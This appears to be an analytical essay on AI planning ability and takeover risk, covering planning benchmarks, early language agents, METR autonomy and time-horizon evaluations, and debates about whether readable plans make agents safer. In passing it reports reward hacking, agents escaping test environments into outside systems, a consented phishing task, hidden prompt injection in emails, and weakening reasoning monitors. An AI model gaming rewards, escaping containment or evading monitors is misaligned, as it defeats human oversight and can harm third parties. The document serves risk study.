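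Newer models can solve nearly all of PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four of its problem sets, two of them disguised. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% on average without any help. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between the sets.

The hardest test so far comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which now includes models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight artificial worlds, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

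| System | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems when random strings replaced the names. Its written reasoning suggests that it often recognised a familiar puzzle from the structure alone, which could have helped it in four of the eight worlds. In the other four, it never seemed to recognise the puzzle, yet it lost only seven problems out of 141, so recall of a known puzzle explains little of the result.

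Results varied widely between the worlds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner and 44 in Childsnack, two worlds where repeating a pattern of actions helps. In Rovers, which involves managing limited resources, it solved 16, while the best conventional planner there solved 34. It also did worse in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, where one careless push can make the goal unreachable.

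Long plans don't always require much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every stack apart and rebuilt the goal from the table, which always works. To do this for hundreds of steps, a system must keep exact track of every block but hardly has to compare alternatives. Gemini's success with this method reflects a large stock of learned routines as much as foresight. Sokoban is a better test of search, and the models' lower scores there suggest that they are worse at searching than at keeping track of positions.

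Keeping track for that long is still a considerable achievement. If mistakes are independent, a system that completes a 200-step plan half the time makes about one mistake every 290 steps. Several valid plans were longer than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps that GPT-5 produced.

### Plans from a model and a separate checker

Kambhampati and his colleagues drew on the early failures to argue, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), that language models can't plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. They proposed having an outside checker, with a correct description of what each action does, accept or reject each suggestion. If the checker finds a fault, it reports it to the model, which tries again.

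The argument depends on separating two parts of planning. A planner has to know which actions are available and what they do, and then order them so that no step spoils another. Language models can learn a lot about the first part from web text. Valmeekam and colleagues held that many claims of planning by language models, such as those about wedding plans, involve only this part, because readers forgive missing steps and little can go wrong with the order.

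The combination had up to 15 rounds of feedback to solve problems that GPT-4 had failed. It solved 41 of 50 in Blocksworld, 35 of 50 in Logistics (a world of packages, trucks and aeroplanes), and only 5 of 50 in a disguised version of Blocksworld.

Repeated guessing could produce similar figures. A system with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 15:

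$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{15} \approx 0.79$$

If GPT-4's attempts were independent, a 10% success rate over 15 attempts would imply about a 0.7% chance of success on each. They weren't independent, since GPT-4 saw what had gone wrong, but the calculation shows why a checker helps so much in one case and so little in the other. A checker can make an unreliable planner reliable only if the planner produces correct plans reasonably often.

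Reasoning models use the checker during training instead, when a program marks their answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this as moving the checker's signal into the model's weights. If they are right, the recent gains support the idea of combining a model with a checker. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems with random names without a checker while it worked, so the claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer fits that model.

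The paper mainly warns that the text a model writes before its answer might not record how it reached that answer. Training usually rewards the final answer without checking the text before it. This weakens one part of Corrêa and colleagues' case, because a model could use its familiarity with a puzzle without writing that it recognised it. The warning doesn't affect the number of valid plans.

A sceptic can still point out that a model doesn't guarantee a valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues discarded invalid plans before counting, but someone relying on the model alone would sometimes act on one. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still calls the planning abilities of language models contested, mainly because of failures that researchers reported between 2023 and 2025.

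For the near-term premise, it matters little whether the model plans alone or with a separate checker. Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive also combined a program that proposed plans with one that judged them. The premise depends more on where a good checker exists. Blocksworld has one because people wrote down all its rules, which nobody can do for politics or business.

### Puzzles that grow until every model fails

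*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-discussed paper from Apple, made a case against reasoning models. It compared them with ordinary models, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its counterpart V3, on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, stacks of blocks and a river crossing.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. The paper concludes that the extra reasoning only raises the size at which the models fail, and that both kinds have the same fundamental limitations.

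The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write out. The Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767. If each move takes ten tokens, the answer is more than 300,000 tokens long. At that rate, the 65,536-token limit on Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning in Corrêa and colleagues' experiments would be enough to list the moves for 12 discs but not for 13.

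The second objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution, so a score of zero on them doesn't measure the model's ability. In the classic river-crossing puzzle, for example, six or more couples cannot all get across in a boat that holds three.

The reply also objects to using the length of a solution as a measure of difficulty. This objection is right, and it applies to several tests of planning. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi by repeating a short rule many times, without any search. A river crossing takes far fewer moves, but the player may have to explore several dead ends first. The Tower of Hanoi therefore mostly tests whether a system can follow a procedure without making mistakes, while a river crossing is closer to a test of foresight.

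These objections show that a model may score zero for reasons other than poor reasoning, but they don't show that the models would have succeeded under fairer conditions. The reply suggests accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints all the moves, which would avoid the limit on length. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model could write one from memory. A new puzzle with a short solution and many dead ends would be a better test than asking for either a full list of moves or a program.

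The results since then are evidence against a fixed limit. GPT-4 had failed at a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes five moves, and GPT-5 later wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a world of lifts and passengers. The problem size at which models fail has grown with each generation. Conventional planners also fail on large problems. Scorpion Maidu, for example, left 126 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems unsolved. We should therefore expect even a real planner with limited time to fail at some size, so such a failure is weak evidence that a system doesn't plan.

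### Games without instructions

All of these puzzles come with their rules, but in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player gets an unfamiliar game and no instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls these abilities exploration, model formation, goal inference and planning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version with six games. Each game had eight to ten levels, and each new level introduced something new to the player.

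A computer can try far more actions than a person would have the patience for, and the organisers of the early version allowed up to 96,000 per game. Because a system might succeed just by trying everything, the benchmark also measures efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents the number of actions a system needs, compared with people, as a measure of how well it learns. A low score can therefore mean either that a system failed or that it wasted many actions.

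People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When the benchmark was released in March, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's new model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two September scores differ because the foundation ran the model with two harnesses. A harness is the program that shows a model the state of the game, stores the game's history and passes on the model's actions. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for every developer's models so that it can compare them. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, meaning the text and other material the model can draw on at any moment. A game's history is long, and a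 model that loses track of earlier discoveries has to repeat them, so handling the history better can save many actions.

The 62.7% score is the right one for measuring progress since March, and even that is a very large gain in six months. But the near-term premise is about what developers can build, and they are free to build a good memory into their systems. If OpenAI's features are general and contain no knowledge of the games, 99.9% better indicates what the whole system can do.

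The speed of the gain is also a reason for caution. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can train on material aimed at a benchmark, even one designed to prevent this. The games that decide the score are not public, but after March developers knew what kind of game to train on. Some of the gain may therefore be in learning new rules within this type of game, a narrower skill than the score suggests.

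### Evidence from inside the networks

A score can't show whether a system used a model of the world or a set of habits, but researchers can also look inside the network. Li and colleagues did this with a small language model in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained it only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by enclosing them. They never showed it a board or gave it the rules. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

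Li and colleagues then trained a second, small network to tell from the first one's internal activity alone which squares were empty and which held a black or a white disc, and it could. When they altered the activity to encode a different board, the model's next moves changed to suit that board. Without this second test, the encoded board might have been a by-product that the model didn't use.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. In symbols, if $\phi(s)$ is the network's representation of board $s$, there should be some internal update $T$ for which

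$$\phi\left(\gamma(s, a)\right) = T\left(\phi(s), a\right)$$

If a system has a model of the board, updating that model for a move should give the same result as making the move on the real board and then representing the new position. The system can then work out where a series of moves leads without making them. GPT-4 did this very badly in PlanBench.

The Othello network had a model of the board, but its training did not reward using that model to plan. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that the training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned to make legal moves rather than winning ones. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned to win. The Othello experiment refutes the claim that a network trained on text-like sequences can only learn surface patterns. It supports the half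 of Carlsmith's condition that concerns having a model of the world, but does not address using that model to choose actions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, features inside the network that represent possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with another suitable word. When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

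So the model had selected an ending in advance and chosen the earlier words to reach it. Bubeck and colleagues had blamed GPT-4's weakness at such tasks on writing one token at a time, but Claude does too. The result of the intervention is also better evidence of planning than a finished poem, which could rhyme by luck or from memory.

The plan is very short, though, and its goal is a sound at the end of a line. Claude had also received further training after learning to predict text, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the ability. But it does show that a language model can use an expected later result to choose its current output, which is the core of planning in both Carlsmith's and Butlin's sense.

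### From closed worlds to open ones

Most of these tests separate making a plan from carrying it out. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 50 tasks. The system either wrote a complete plan or acted step by step. When acting step by step, it could inspect the current state at any time, but it failed immediately if it tried an action the rules didn't allow.

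The best success rate on solvable tasks fell from 78% for written plans to 40% when the systems had to act, even though they could always have asked for the full description, written the same plan and carried it out. The agents often changed the state without looking at it first, and most failures came from actions that were not allowed at that moment. They also recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive one, so the figures may be far too low for the strongest systems of 2026. But the comparison shows that a good score for written plans doesn't guarantee that a model will act equally well.

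Even if a model scored perfectly for acting in these test worlds, they would still differ greatly from the one Carlsmith has in mind. In Blocksworld, every action has a guaranteed effect, nothing changes unless the planner changes it, and nobody tries to stop the planner. ARC-AGI-3 removes the instructions but keeps a small world with a definite end. A planner trying to gain power would have to deal with people who hide their intentions and change their behaviour once they notice the plan, and it would have no complete list of available actions.

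The test designers also choose the objective. Blocksworld problems state the goal, while players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the goal the designers set. A system that solved every game would show that it can work out what someone else counts as success and achieve it, but not that it can pursue an aim of its own across many tasks. This limitation matters less for Carlsmith's definition, which includes systems that plan only when someone gives them a task, than for his later claims about systems seeking power that nobody intended them to seek.

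Good scores in closed worlds aren't frightening in themselves, because conventional planners can get them too. Scorpion Maidu, running on a single processor, solves almost as many of Corrêa and colleagues' problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but like AlphaGo it lacks strategic awareness. Gemini is more significant for the near-term premise because the network that plans also contains a great deal of knowledge about people and institutions. In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing systems lacked either planning or strategic awareness. The best language models can now plan, though unevenly, and have much of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires.

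The controlled tests can't show whether a model combines planning with knowledge of the world, because researchers replaced meaningful names with random strings to stop models from using that knowledge. This made the results convincing as evidence of planning, but a system with strategic awareness would have to use what it knows about the world when it plans.

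## The first agents built from language models

Chatbots in early 2023 answered a message and then stopped. Around the same time, programmers began to build language agents by putting a chatbot's language model inside an ordinary program that supplied a goal, a record of past events and ways to act. To plan well, the model has to use its knowledge of shops, elections or computers, which is the kind of knowledge that the tests with disguised words were designed to exclude.

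### Twenty-five characters in a simulated town

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, described one of the earliest designs in detail. They created Smallville, a video-game town with 25 characters, and used the model behind ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to decide what each character did. A character started with one paragraph about its job, personality and relationships, which the program split into separate memories. The program then worked as follows:

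1. It wrote everything that happened near the character to a file in plain English, such as "the refrigerator is empty".
2. The model scored each new memory for importance, from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up).
3. The file soon grew too long for the model to read, so the program selected the memories that mattered most at that moment.
4. Two or three times a day, the model read the latest 100 entries and suggested questions they might answer. It then drew general conclusions, for instance that a student was devoted to his research, and the program added these to the file.
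5. The model wrote an agenda for the day with five to eight items, then divided it into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.
6. As the day went on, the program showed the model each new observation and asked whether the character should react. If so, the model rewrote the rest of the plan.

The selection in the third step used a simple sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

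The program scaled each term to lie between 0 and 1. Recency fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program had last used the memory. Relevance measured how closely the memory's meaning matched the current situation.

Without a stored plan, the model made a character called Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. With a stored plan, he ate once and went to the library. Unlike a plan that a chatbot merely announces, this one affected later behaviour, because the program kept showing it to the model.

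The best-known character is Sam Moore, who ran for mayor. Park and colleagues had put his candidacy into his memory at the start, and he told other characters about it when he met them. After two days of game time, eight of the 25 characters, including Sam, knew he was running. Some philosophers later told a stronger version, in which everyone in town was discussing his chances by the end of one day.

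A Valentine's Day party was a better test of whether plans worked. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold it, and she invited people and decorated the café. Of the 12 others who heard about the party, five came, three had other commitments, and four expressed interest but never added it to their plans for the day. Another character remembered that he meant to discuss the election at the party but wasn't sure it was happening.

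Park and colleagues wanted to make characters believable rather than competent. They asked 100 people to rank interview answers from the full system, from versions with parts removed, and from crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) playing the same characters. The full system ranked first, and removing reflection, planning or observation made the answers less believable. This shows that these parts improve the imitation of a person, but a believable character need not be good at achieving anything. Park and colleagues wrote that the characters' behaviour does not imply "genuine agency".

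### Voyager and Auto-GPT in Minecraft

Auto-GPT, a free program from 2023 meant for practical work, had GPT-4 break a user's goal into smaller goals and work through them in a loop. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared their agent with a version of Auto-GPT they had rebuilt for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools.

Voyager also used GPT-4, but added three parts. The first suggested new tasks suited to what the agent had already achieved. The second stored every program that worked for reuse. The third ran each new program, returned any error messages to GPT-4 and asked a second copy of GPT-4 whether the task was complete. After four failed attempts, the agent moved on to another task.

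| Goal | Voyager | Rebuilt Auto-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tools | 3 of 3 runs, 6 rounds on average | 3 of 3 runs, 92 rounds |
| Stone tools | 3 of 3 runs, 11 rounds | 3 of 3 runs, 94 rounds |
| Iron tools | 3 of 3 runs, 21 rounds | 3 of 3 runs, 135 rounds |
| Diamond tools | 1 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Four unfamiliar tasks in a new world | 12 of 12 runs | 0 of 12 runs |

Each round is one exchange with the model. The agents had at most 160 rounds for the tools and 50 for each unfamiliar task.

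When Wang and colleagues replaced Voyager's task suggestions with random ones, it found 93% fewer kinds of item. Removing the check on whether a task was complete reduced the number by 73%. Voyager and Auto-GPT used the same model, so Voyager's large lead came from the surrounding program. The model mattered too, since Voyager found 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote the code for each task as when GPT-3.5 did.

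Voyager still got stuck on some tasks. It suggested making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, and GPT-4 repeatedly tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The copy of GPT-4 that checked the agent's work sometimes failed to recognise a success. The agent also had an easier job than a human player, because it received the game as text and could use ready-made commands for actions such as mining a block. Minecraft is also one of the most written-about games in the world, and GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about which tool to make next, so much of Voyager's apparent foresight may have been recall.

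### Whether GPT-4 could survive on its own

A system seeking power would need money and computers. A group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became the independent evaluator METR tested whether GPT-4 could acquire them and copy itself. OpenAI gave the group early access to the model but not the ability to train it further. Beth Barnes first described the tests in the group's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (March 2023). She wrote that the group didn't think existing systems were capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

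The full results appeared in December in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines a system as having the dangerous ability if it can make money, use it to obtain computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition does not require the system to escape from its developer, because someone might steal or leak the model.

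Researchers built three agents from GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up another language model on a rented server. All four agents could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and delegate work to further copies. The agents solved only the easiest tasks. The researchers thought surviving in the real world would be considerably harder than the tasks the agents failed, so they concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of it.

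In one of the hardest tasks, an agent had to obtain a Harvard student's password with a fraudulent email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the messages. The agent took more than a hundred actions. It split the job into sensible parts but left out Harvard when it delegated the background research. The research therefore covered a different person with the same name, and the agent based its email on that person's life. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents on other tasks also proposed plausible plans and carried out many single steps, but consistently failed to recover when something went wrong. Some runs ended only because the agent was repeating itself in a loop.

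The group warned that its results applied only to these four agents and did not show the limits of what GPT-4 could do. It expected that further training, even for some other purpose, could produce much more competent agents.

Later models did better on related tests. TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* lists scores on skills such as passing identity checks and obtaining computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 68%. The tasks differ from the 2023 tasks, and a score on separate skills doesn't show that a model could combine them to survive on its own. The results are also too old to describe the models of 2026.

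### One success and a rate of success

A single successful run proves that a system can do something under the conditions of that run. People could reasonably have doubted that a language model could make diamond tools without further training until Voyager did so in one of three runs.

It was not enough to show how often Voyager would succeed. One success in three runs fits a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%, using the usual 95% interval. Even three successes out of three are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only half the time will produce that result in one set of three out of eight:

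$$0.5^3 = 0.125$$

The same caution applies to failures. In the test of GPT-4, each agent attempted each task only once, for a total of 48 runs, so an agent may sometimes be able to complete a task it failed.

How reliable a system must be depends on the consequences of failure. A system that sends fraudulent emails can succeed even if very few of them work, because it can send a million. A system trying to take power from people who resist needs to be more reliable, because an early failure may alert them and lead them to shut it down. A demonstration can therefore be strong evidence that one component of a dangerous system is possible, but much weaker evidence for Dung's first premise, which concerns AI that would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity.

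### Three things between language agents and AGI

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued from these early agents that a language model can reason and write fluently but can't form memories or carry out long plans by itself. The surrounding program makes up for this by storing sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans, and the model uses them to work out what to do.

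They think of AGI as an agent that can make complex long-term plans and pursue them effectively for a wide range of goals. Language agents can already write such plans, so on this account they need three more things:

- means of action that let them carry out their plans
- enough memory to keep long plans and update them
- a model that reasons well enough to pursue a complex plan and revise it when circumstances change

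Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see nothing in principle that prevents language agents from acquiring all three. They conclude that if AGI is possible, it is possible in the form of a language agent.

This doesn't give a date, because it would still be true if the third need took two centuries to meet. The two philosophers assume a significant chance of AGI by 2070 rather than arguing for it. But their list makes the near-term premise easier to test, because we can check how well the best systems meet each need instead of asking whether language models lack some unnamed capacity.

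The first need, a means of action, is largely met for work on a computer. The agents of 2023 had a few game commands, or a command line and an unreliable text browser. Newer agents repair large software projects, and in 2026 some broke out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. Agents still lack the means to do most physical work.

Memory has improved, but it still depends heavily on the program surrounding the model. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own features for managing context than with the standard harness. The games in that benchmark are also short compared with a plan that runs for months.

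Reasoning has improved most. GPT-3.5, which ran Smallville, solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of them. Agents also need to revise their plans, and the evidence on that is more mixed. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' experiment, smaller models often acted without checking how the situation had changed. METR's later measurements of how long agents can work are better evidence about the strongest systems.

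In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) also expected highly autonomous agents in the near to medium term, though he thought language models could not yet plan and reason well enough to work reliably without supervision when the stakes were high. He based his forecast on significant progress over the previous two years and the billions of dollars companies were spending on further progress. The spending would have been weak evidence without the record of improvement. His forecast has held up well for agents that work on computers.

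### Why readable plans might make agents safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see the success of language agents as good news for people who fear an AI takeover. They accept that such agents could become AGI, and argue that this would make a catastrophe much less likely.

Their reason is that older learning systems had to infer their goals from rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. In another, a system learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them for their own sake.

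A user can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, or tell it that keys are only useful for opening chests. The model interprets ordinary language well enough to identify what the user means. The agent also writes its plans in English, so a person or another program can read them and stop a dangerous one.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Carlsmith's estimates. They leave out his first two claims, about whether advanced AI will be feasible and whether people will want to build it, and multiply his probabilities for the other four:

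$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

The four factors are the probabilities that safe systems will be much harder to build, that some systems will then seek power, that their power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. The 10% is therefore the risk if AGI is developed. Carlsmith's overall estimate differs because it also accounts for the chance that AGI isn't developed.

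In their first example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suppose that language agents make the first and third factors ten times smaller and halve the second:

$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

The risk falls 200-fold, from 10% to 0.05%. In a more cautious example, they halve the first and third factors and reduce the second by a quarter, which lowers the risk to about 1.9%. They suggest a roughly tenfold reduction overall, which is between the two examples.

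The lower figure requires great confidence that AGI will take this form. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it will, with a risk of 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it will be some other kind of system, with the risk still at 10%. The total is then

$$0.9 \times 0.0005 + 0.1 \times 0.10 \approx 0.01$$

That is 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the other systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their estimates already allow for how widely people will use language agents, which they expect to be more capable, easier to use and more attractive to customers who want to understand a system's decisions. But a risk of 0.05% would leave almost no room for error in that forecast.

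If they are right about safety, evidence that agents are near could still leave a person less worried overall. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2070 at 65% and accepts the original 10% has a combined risk of 6.5%. If, because of language agents, they raise the first figure to 80% and lower the second to 1.9%, the combined risk falls to about 1.5%. If only the first change is justified, the combined risk rises to 8%.

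Lazar shares some of their optimism. Because language models handle moral concepts well, he thinks a user could tell an agent to pursue a goal only at reasonable cost and to ask when unsure. No earlier kind of AI could follow such an instruction. But he also sees problems that readable goals don't solve. Developers make chatbots safer by having people or other models rate their text, which works because the text is the behaviour they want to improve. Improving the text an agent writes may not make its actions safe. Language models also don't clearly separate commands from other text, so someone could hide an instruction in an email and take over an agent that reads it.

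Smallville had already produced a mild example of an agent whose goals changed under outside influence, even though anyone could read its memory file. Isabella rarely rejected other characters' suggestions for her party, even when they didn't fit her interests. Eventually she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature, an interest the others had talked her into.

An earlier version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper said that language agents have beliefs and desires, while the later version says only that they function as though they do. A reader of the earlier version doubted whether such agents would be competent enough. The reader pointed out that people plan with everything their brains have learned, while a language agent has only what it has written down. The reader asked how much of a person's knowledge text can capture, and what would happen when the world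 changed and the model lacked the concepts to understand it.

### From assembled agents to trained ones

Developers later dealt with much of the competence problem by changing the model itself, but the first agents were built around existing models. Voyager's designers never trained GPT-4 and had no access to its weights, so the agent saved what it learned in a file of programs. Making the same mistake a thousand times left GPT-4 just as likely to make it again unless the surrounding program supplied a reminder.

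To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt a task many times with the tools it will later use. They score each complete attempt and adjust the weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely. The training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ records a whole attempt, including the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. $\pi_\theta$ is how the model with weights $\theta$ chooses what to do, and $R(\tau)$ is the score. When the score depends on the whole attempt, the model can learn to check a file before changing it, or to drop an approach that isn't working, because those choices lead to success later. The agents in the GPT-4 test lacked this ability to recover, and Kinniment and colleagues were right to expect that training would help.

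Trained agents are better evidence than assembled ones that agentic AI is near. In Smallville, the program decided when to plan and made the character follow the plan. A trained model can decide for itself when to plan and when to change course, so we can learn more about the model from its behaviour.

The same training weakens the argument that language agents are safer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended investing in language agents over agents trained by reinforcement learning. They suggested that the safest path might be to keep a model like GPT-4 and improve only its memory and means of action. They foresaw that investment would shift to reinforcement learning if it gave better results, but proposed limiting reinforcement learning to narrow tasks within a language agent. Developers instead used it to train the language model that does the planning.

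A user still tells the resulting agent what to do in plain English, and it is very unlikely to misunderstand an instruction to stack two bricks. But a reward now also shapes its behavior, and that reward can be as badly chosen for a language model as for the system with the Lego bricks. A model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to pass the tests without doing the job, and the user's instruction would be the same whether or not it had.

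Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also thought that the model inside an agent would have trouble pursuing aims of its own, since nobody would tell it that its answers controlled an agent. That assumption was already false for the agents in the GPT-4 test, whose instructions described the goal and the available actions, and it is even less true of a model that has spent much of its training acting as an agent.

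Developers can still directly check the part of the two philosophers' argument that concerns readable reasoning. The philosophers knew of an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and an early Claude wrote justifications that left out what had influenced their answers, but they were not strongly worried, partly because they couldn't reproduce the result with GPT-4. In September 2026, however, OpenAI stated that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable. The statement deserves weight because a company has little to gain from exaggerating such a problem in its flagship model.

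"Less reliable" does not mean useless, and a monitor can still look at an agent's actions. But readable plans were the main reason for making the third factor ten times smaller in the calculation that led to 0.05%. If that factor returns to Carlsmith's 0.4 and the other reductions stay, the result is

$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.005$$

The risk is then 0.5%, ten times the original result. If badly chosen rewards also make safe systems as hard to build as Carlsmith thought, the first factor returns to 0.4 and the risk is about 5%, half his figure.

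## How long AI systems can work without help

In 2023, METR's researchers watched agents built from GPT-4 start long tasks sensibly and then fail to recover from their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described a measure METR has since developed, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to AI systems becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

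METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
2. The AI system gets the same instructions and usually six attempts at each task. A program scores the results.
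3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI runs. METR (2026) lists confusing the two as a common misreading of its work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours on an app resembling the office chat program Slack. That figure is running time, so it can't be compared with a horizon.

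A system can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This makes the time horizon more relevant to planning than most benchmark scores.

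### From seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. Later models could do far longer tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
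| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from January 2026, when METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% reduction would still leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, more than 70 times GPT-4's horizon.

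The newest figures are much less certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate its time horizon, and these models failed few of the tasks. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

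Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they cover different periods.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first paper, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR in November 2026, according to press reports | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

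The shortest estimate uses the fewest models, so one unusual result can change it a lot. METR (2026) also found the trend sensitive to the choice of tasks.

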